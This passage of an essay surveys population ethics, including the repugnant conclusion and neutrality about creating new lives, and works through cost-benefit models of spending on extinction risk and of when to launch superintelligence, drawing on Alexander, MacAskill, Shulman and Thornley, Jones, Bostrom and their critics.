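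This gives Alexander the answer he wanted, and for a better reason than that he likes World A. The drawback is that adding C to the options changes the comparison between A and B. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote two essays partly in response to the review, compares this sort of pattern to choosing chocolate over vanilla, then paying to switch to vanilla on learning that there is also strawberry. That looks foolish with ice cream but less so here, since the presence of C changes what the people in B could have had.

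### What the 29 signatories agreed

MacAskill supports his position with a public statement he signed, *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021). The review quotes him attributing it to 29 philosophers, but Dean Spears (2021), another signatory, describes the group as philosophers, economists and demographers. The signatories agreed that implying the repugnant conclusion is not enough to show that a theory is inadequate, and that avoiding the conclusion should stop being the central goal of research in population ethics.

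The 29 philosophers who signed the statement disagree about whether the conclusion is true. Spears writes that some of them think it is, others are unsure but would not be much troubled if it were true, and others think it makes no sense. Alexander wrote that he hated to disagree with them, but he does, because he treats the repugnant conclusion as decisive. He could still reject the conclusion and sign the statement if he thought every alternative had equally serious faults.

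Readers of Spears's announcement questioned whether a journal should publish a list of people who agree, with little new argument. One asked how anyone would know whether 30 equally prominent scholars held the opposite view. Plant worries that MacAskill's readers will think philosophers have reluctantly agreed on the total view, when many still reject it outright. The signatures show that respected experts can tolerate the repugnant conclusion, which is some evidence against dismissing it out of hand, but they give Alexander no reason to find it less repugnant.

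### Neutrality and the empty world

Two other critics of the book rejected the repugnant conclusion more confidently than Alexander did. The philosopher Kieran Setiya argued in *The New Moral Mathematics*, his review in the Boston Review, that MacAskill's case rests on contentious claims in population ethics. By MacAskill's reasoning, if 8 trillion people are still to come, a one-in-a-million cut in the risk of extinction is worth 8 million lives on average, which outweighs saving a million people today. Setiya replies, in a passage Steele quotes, that if neutrality is right, the extra lives do not in themselves make the world better, and small risks of extinction no longer outweigh everything else.

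In *We owe the future, but why?*, Hoel objects to adding up moral value. He thinks utilitarians treat it like dirt, something to heap up and trade, so that enough stubbed toes would equal the Holocaust. He argues that some harms differ in kind and that no number of small harms adds up to a great one. When told that every moral theory has repugnant implications, he answered that he wasn't sure how anyone would prove it. Arrhenius had already proved something close to it for theories that rank populations. Hoel can reply that a morality of rights or duties need not rank populations, but he still needs some way to judge policies that change which people will exist and how many.

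The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell wrote against both of them in 2022. He argued that neutrality implies a future utopia is no better than a barren rock, and that a good enough party for everyone now alive could compensate for the end of humanity. People who find the party appealing because they would be invited can instead imagine Cleopatra making the same decision thousands of years ago. Neutrality also fails to give its defenders the result they want, because it puts utopia on a par with the vast, barely happy population rather than above it. Chappell added that the same puzzle arises within one life. A century of bliss seems better than an endless stretch of barely pleasant moments, but nobody solves that puzzle by being neutral about extra years, since early death would then be harmless.

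A commenter replied that neutrality is only the view that new lives aren't good for their own sake. If people who exist now want humanity to continue, their wish still counts. The commenter also thought the Cleopatra example persuades readers because they fear losing the lives they already have. The reply is fair for the actual world, where most people do want humanity to continue, but it fails if the party is good enough to make up for their disappointment.

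Steele's objection is more damaging because it concerns what neutrality implies for present people. If two people are at welfare levels 3 and 4, adding a third at 1 is neutral, so the new outcome is not worse than the old one. An outcome with all three at 3 is better than that, since it is more equal and has a higher total. It therefore cannot be worse than the original either, although the second person has dropped from 4 to 3. The neutral addition has offset a real loss, and a similar argument shows that it can offset gains. Setiya had said of Parfit's comparison that many people see the wider gap between peace and the death of 99% of humanity. Steele replies that on Setiya's view even world peace and extinction are probably incommensurate, despite the huge gain to everyone alive, because peace also brings countless new people into existence. She leaves open that some version of neutrality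 may escape this problem. Roberts's version is a candidate, since it counts the losses of people who exist and ignores the supposed losses of those who never do.

### Whether Alexander gave up on philosophy

Alexander had written that his refusal was "anti-intellectual" and defeated the point of philosophy, and many readers took this seriously. In the follow-up, he said that he had been joking and that he was doing what other moral philosophers do, which is to test intuitions against each other and see which survive. He was surer that the repugnant conclusion was bad than that every step towards it was sound, so he rejected the argument, though he did not know which step was wrong. He preferred to leave this part of population ethics vague until someone found rules that violated his intuitions less.

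Alexander Berger, one of the 29 signatories, brought up "getting off the crazy train", which means following unusual arguments up to a point and then refusing to go further. Scott Alexander replied that he hadn't got off anything. He believes in AI risk because he thinks the evidence shows it is coming, and he can't choose what the evidence shows. He can't ignore animals either, because he already believes suffering is wrong, and whether animals suffer is a question of fact. But if someone tells him to treat potential people like real ones and he doesn't share that moral intuition, he thinks no fact obliges him to agree. He described himself as more or less a moral anti-realist, someone who thinks there are no moral truths independent of what people value.

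Carlsmith shares Alexander's starting point and agrees that nobody can force Alexander to leave World A. But he thinks anti-realists still have reason to make their values systematic. He identifies three claims behind the repugnant conclusion: that it is good to help everyone who exists while adding worthwhile lives, that it is good to raise the total, the average and equality together in a fixed population, and that if one world is better than a second and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third. Someone who accepts all three and still prefers utopia contradicts themselves, and has to give up either one of the claims or the preference.

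They could drop the third claim and let their preferences go in a circle. The standard objection is that a trader could then charge them a little for each swap until they were back where they began, with less money. Carlsmith thinks this argument proves less than people suppose, because such traders are rare and giving up a cherished preference is also a loss. His second essay offers self-knowledge as a positive reason for consistency. A person may dismiss concern for future generations because they think their own common-sense position has no ugly implications, when no such position exists. Vague values are also hard to correct. A slaveholder who followed his intuitions case by case, and never asked whether they fit his belief that all men are equal, would have seen nothing to change.

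Carlsmith is right that Alexander's preference for World A is too small a part of a theory to rely on. It covers only his choice among a few imaginary worlds and doesn't help decide how much to spend on preventing extinction.

### What makes extinction worse than the deaths it causes

Holden Karnofsky, in *Debating myself on whether "extra lives lived" are as good*, asks whether preventing extinction is like saving the 8 billion people alive today, the 80 billion who will live over the next ten generations, or 625 quadrillion. Alexander's population ethics points to the first answer, yet he also thinks extinction would be "extra bad". If creating happy people has no value, it isn't clear what would make it extra bad.

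Roberts discusses a case by the philosopher Jonathan Glover in which humanity could go extinct without anyone dying early. Everyone alive can take a pill that makes them as happy as possible but infertile. In Roberts's version, taking it raises existing people's wellbeing from 8 to 10, and the many people who would otherwise have lived at 10 never exist. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, who believes that human extinction would be the worst of all practically possible outcomes, concludes that if taking the pill is bad, it must be because of the people who would have had good lives. Roberts replies that he still has to show that a person's loss counts against an outcome in which that person never exists. She is willing to say that, other things equal, extinction is neither better nor worse than survival.

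That is the consistent course for someone who holds only Alexander's revised view, and it means abandoning the idea that extinction is extra bad. The view may also favour the pill because it forbids creating lives below zero, and by his own rough estimate about a tenth of people have such lives. If those lives count against the future and good lives count for nothing, a future of 50 quadrillion people would include about 5 quadrillion lives that count against it, with nothing to offset them. Alexander never drew this conclusion and would surely reject it, but to do so he has to let good lives offset bad ones or find something else in the future worth having.

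In the follow-up, Alexander wrote that he was sympathetic to a galactic civilisation, "but only because it's glorious", not because it would contain many mildly contented people. He said he would prefer a galaxy with just 5,000 humans, whose robots build beautiful monuments and do good science on every inhabited world, to the city of Jonesboro, Arkansas, with its 80,000 people, preserved unchanged forever. The galaxy has about 6% as many people, but he did not think his preference depended on their being more than ten times happier.

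This would explain why extinction is worse than the deaths it causes, without implying that more people are always better. It would also justify refuges and plans for rebuilding, since a few survivors could still found a great civilisation. But it is a concern for the long-term future for its own sake, and Alexander doesn't indicate how much it should weigh against the lives of people today. It also makes an AI takeover harder to judge. In his galaxy, robots already do the building, while the humans know about it and appreciate it. If AI systems could appreciate it too, the glory might survive without any humans, and his objection to a takeover would be that it killed people.

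## Where counting only people alive today leads: spending, speed and the quality of the future

Alexander's review ends by asking which practical questions longtermists and everyone else would disagree on. Economists and philosophers have since calculated what follows if only existing people count. Whether future people count makes little difference to government spending, but it matters much more for how fast to build advanced AI and whether to improve a future that humanity will reach anyway.

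### What governments should spend

Governments already decide how much to spend on safety using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount worth spending to prevent one expected death. They estimate it from what people pay for bike helmets or the extra wages they demand for dangerous work. In 2021 the US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million, with a low estimate of about $7 million. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this method to events that would kill at least 5 billion people.

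Like Lifland, they start from Toby Ord's 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics over a century, and they add his 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Spread evenly over the decades, these give each American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. Shulman and Thornley then propose a programme of vaccine development, pathogen monitoring, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over the decade, of which AI would take at most $10 billion, and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to the United States is:

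- Lives: each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points, which across 330 million people saves 181,500 lives on average.
- Value: at $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting: at 7% a year for ten years, that shrinks to $646 billion.

About 80% of the years of life saved go to Americans already alive, so their share is worth $517 billion, still more than the cost. Shulman and Thornley consider a reduction of 0.5 points more realistic. The benefits are over 20 times the costs with that reduction, a 3% discount rate and the department's main value for a life.

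The figure of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement, which Shulman and Thornley support by asking readers to imagine a thousand worlds like this one and to agree that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. On their most cautious assumptions, the programme's benefits to living Americans fall below its cost if the true figure is less than about 0.08. The case for the pandemic measures doesn't depend on this judgement. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures cost.

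Shulman and Thornley give longtermism a limited role in public policy. A government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad would have to cut pensions and medical care for tiny reductions in existential risk, and voters would not tolerate it. They also think the extra spending would achieve little, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies the most effective measures, and each measure leaves less risk for the next to reduce. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading, and a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it spreads, so the total risk is 1%. Halving either chance cuts the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but halving the other afterwards cuts it by only 0.25.

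The main exception is refuges, which again depend on concern for humanity's future. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to persuade their fellow citizens, and they want governments to spend what citizens are willing to pay on moral grounds. Five dollars from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year, which they think would pay for extensive refuges. They cite a survey in which 23% of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences. Alexander's intuition that extinction is "extra bad" therefore seems fairly common, at least among people who have been asked to think about those consequences.

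### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones reaches much larger sums for AI alone. He reasons that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual American output per person, about $85,000. He compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

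People in his model divide their income between consumption and reducing a single extinction risk, which arrives after ten years. In the baseline case the risk is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Jones's approximate condition for spending anything at all is:

effectiveness × years of spending × willingness to pay > 1

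Effectiveness is 0.5 and the period is 10 years. To find willingness to pay, Jones lowers the value of a life to $7.5 million, because a 40-year-old will have lived ten of about forty remaining years by the time the risk arrives. After discounting, that is about 120 times a year's consumption. Multiplying this by the 0.5% risk that spending can remove gives 0.6 of a year's GDP. The product of the three quantities is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1.

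With no weight on future generations, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk is 15.8% of GDP a year. Changing one assumption at a time can lower it to 5.9%, if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, or raise it to 23.2%, if the initial risk is 2%. It falls to zero if either the removable share or the effectiveness of spending is five times smaller, or if the initial risk is only 0.1%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of runs and at least 1% in 65.1%. When he gave weight to one future generation as large as the present population, the average rose to 18.4% and the share of runs with no spending fell to 15%.

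These percentages look too high by Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years' GDP. Removing all of the removable risk is worth 0.6 of a year's GDP, and this spending removes two-thirds of it, so the benefit is only about 0.4 of a year's GDP. The model seems to include the effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. If the cost covers all ten years, the factor of 10 drops out of the condition, the product becomes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the best amount to spend in the baseline case is zero.

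The case for spending still holds after this correction if the money reduces risk by more than Jones assumes. American GDP is about $28 trillion a year, so in his baseline case $400 billion would lower the risk by about 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect the same sum to lower it by at least 20 times as much, which would easily justify the spending. The result depends mostly on how much each dollar reduces the risk, which was also the main uncertainty in Lifland's estimates for donors.

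### Why a donor needs a stricter test

A programme can pass a government's cost-benefit test and still be a poor use of a donation. If a life is worth $10 million, a government should fund a programme that saves one for $9 million. A donor with $9 million could instead save about 2,000 lives through charities that save one for about $4,500, the GiveWell figure in Lifland's table.

A government using cost-benefit analysis asks whether its citizens would rather have the extra safety or keep the money, while a donor asks where in the world the money does the most good. Shulman and Thornley's programme costs about $2.2 million per American life saved, well within the government's limit. Counting lives worldwide, a 0.1-point reduction in the chance of 5 billion deaths saves 5 million lives on average, at $80,000 per life. With their preferred estimate of 0.5 points, the cost falls to $16,000,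 still more than three times what the charities need to save a life.

These are averages for a programme of mostly pandemic measures. Shulman and Thornley don't estimate the effect of the AI work separately. For its $10 billion to save as many lives as the charities would, the AI work alone would have to lower the risk by about 0.044 percentage points. Donors can also pay for advocacy. If spending $100 million on persuading Congress raised the chance of the whole programme going ahead by one percentage point, it would save 50,000 lives on average for $2,000 each, with taxpayers paying the rest. So a donor who counts only present people may still have good reason to work on existential risk, but needs estimates like these to show it. Alexander's claim that nobody needs longtermism is much easier to defend as advice to governments than as advice to donors.

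### How fast to build superintelligence

Money spent on safety research lowers the risk from AI without necessarily delaying its benefits. Slowing AI down, however, also delays any cures it might bring, and people die while they wait. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), whose earlier papers helped to found longtermism, considers when to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. He counts only people who already exist, and compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

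His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Let p be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises average life expectancy if:

(1 − p) × life expectancy with superintelligence > life expectancy without it

The break-even risk is therefore:

p = 1 − (life expectancy without superintelligence ÷ life expectancy with it)

Bostrom puts remaining life expectancy without superintelligence at 40 years, roughly the world's life expectancy at birth of 73 minus a median age of a little over 30. With superintelligence, he assumes medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years (1/0.0007). The break-even risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, it would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The 97% figure depends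 on a cure for ageing, but even a modest gain in lifespan would justify a risk that most people would find shocking.

Bostrom's next model allows for delay, during which safety research lowers the risk. Suppose the risk today is 50%. Launching now gives each person 700 expected years. Waiting a year means a one-in-forty chance of dying first, a loss of 17.5 expected years, partly offset by the year lived in the meantime. Each percentage point of risk is worth 14 years, so the delay pays only if it lowers the risk by more than about 1.2 points. The best delay is:

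t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the initial risk, r is the continuous rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the logarithm is negative, the best delay is zero. For an initial risk of 50%, the formula gives:

| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
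| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |

Very slow progress favours an immediate launch because waiting achieves too little, while very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary. Someone concerned for the far future would reach quite different answers, since a few decades' delay matters very little compared with millions of years. Bostrom notes that his 2003 paper found even very long delays can be worthwhile from that perspective if they lower existential risk.

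In his fuller models, caring less about distant years usually favours waiting, but it can favour an earlier launch if life afterwards would be much better. Risk aversion also lengthens the delay. An independent treatment for ageing could justify waiting for decades, because more of the people alive today would survive to benefit. Giving priority to the worst off shortens the delay, because the old, sick and poor have less to lose.

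The most important addition is that safety research probably becomes much more productive once researchers can study the actual system. Bostrom therefore often finds it best to build the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, the length of the pause should depend on the results.

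Nobody knows how much a pause would reduce the risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models this, drawing on judgements by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory developing at full speed has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. If it first devotes all its computing power to safety research and then develops at the normal pace, with no milestone more than a year late, the risk falls to 8%. By Bostrom's figures, about 2.5% of people would die during that year, so someone who counts only present people should gladly accept the delay. But if safety research is much less productive than Gan's scenario requires, the same reduction in risk could take years.

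### Bostrom's disclaimers and his critics

Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. A badly designed pause could push development into secret or military projects, or become a permanent ban. His models also leave out anything owed to future generations. In a preface to the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says that the companion analysis from the standpoint of existential risk might never get done. Replying to comments there, he added that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, though he thinks it may still deserve some weight in a more complicated moral view.

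The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström does not accept this defence. In *Full speed ahead!*, he complains that the restriction to existing people works as "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown conclusions that others will use to justify racing ahead. He thinks most people would reject even a 1% risk of annihilation in exchange for a thousand years of life. He would require the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched superintelligence, and points out that Bostrom never mentions consent.

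Jan Kulveit, a LessWrong commenter, made the related objection that a surgeon asks what the patient wants, but Bostrom's calculation counts only the length and quality of people's lives. Many people alive today also want their children to flourish and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he had considered concern for relatives. People who care about their grandchildren may want a delay, but people who care about their elderly parents may want the opposite. He also argued that governments act much more as if they were serving their present citizens than as if every possible future person counted equally. Another commenter answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction as long as everyone now alive is happy.

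That answer is good, and it applies to Alexander too. Bostrom notes that p can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. His simplest formula therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Few people would accept the certain deaths. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than the deaths it involves should find the gamble even worse, since it would probably leave no survivors.

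Another commenter feared that whoever controlled a superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death and would lower the break-even risk. Someone else complained that Bostrom examines how a treatment for ageing would change the best launch date, but never estimates how likely such a treatment is without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer, though he thought it had been slow so far.

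Bostrom's results support MacAskill's 2022 warning that concern for one's own life can become a reason to speed AI up. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, had already found that selfish actors should accept riskier gambles than people concerned for humanity as a whole. Bostrom's calculations often involve substantial risks, and they don't refute Alexander's case for safety research, since removing each percentage point of risk adds 14 years of expected life per person. But a reader persuaded only by the danger to people alive today has no firm reason to support a long pause.

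### Improving the futures in which humanity survives

Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, the opening essay of MacAskill's 2025 series, divides work on the long-term future into two kinds. Work on "Surviving" lowers the chance of a future with almost no value, such as one after extinction or an AI takeover. Work on "Flourishing" raises the value of the future if no such catastrophe happens, measured against the best that humanity could feasibly achieve.

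He illustrates the difference with numbers close to his own views. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that, if it survives, the future will on average be 10% as good as it could be.

- Removing all risk to survival adds 20 percentage points of probability to a future worth 10%, a gain of 2% of the best possible value.
- Making the future as good as possible raises its value from 10% to 100% in the 80% of cases where humanity survives, a gain of 72%.

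The second gain is 36 times as large. Raising the value of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk. MacAskill adds that a world that only just avoids extinction is likely to be badly coordinated, so its future may be worse than average. He also expects people to put less effort into Flourishing, since self-interest already gives them a reason to prevent disasters that could kill them.

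This comparison shows how much room there is for improvement, but not how much anyone can achieve. MacAskill calls tractability the strongest argument against his position, so he stops short of ranking Flourishing first. He suggests reducing the danger that a small group seizes power, giving advanced AI good and reflective values as well as making it correctable, and deciding carefully how to govern space and what rights digital beings should have. He would aim for what he calls "viatopia", a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish and people make major decisions after careful reflection. He prefers this to committing humanity to one vision of utopia.

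The 10% figure is the most debatable part of the calculation. A future could seem wonderful by today's standards and still score very low, because MacAskill compares it with the best that might be possible. Someone who doesn't think it matters whether additional happy people exist will see such a future as falling much less short of that best. The near-term case gives little reason to improve such a future further, and MacAskill says special obligations to people in the present generally favour work on survival.

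Bostrom's assumptions complicate this division. If people alive today might live for 1,400 years, they have a strong personal interest in who controls advanced AI and what values it has. A dictatorship lasting a thousand years would then endanger them as well as their descendants.
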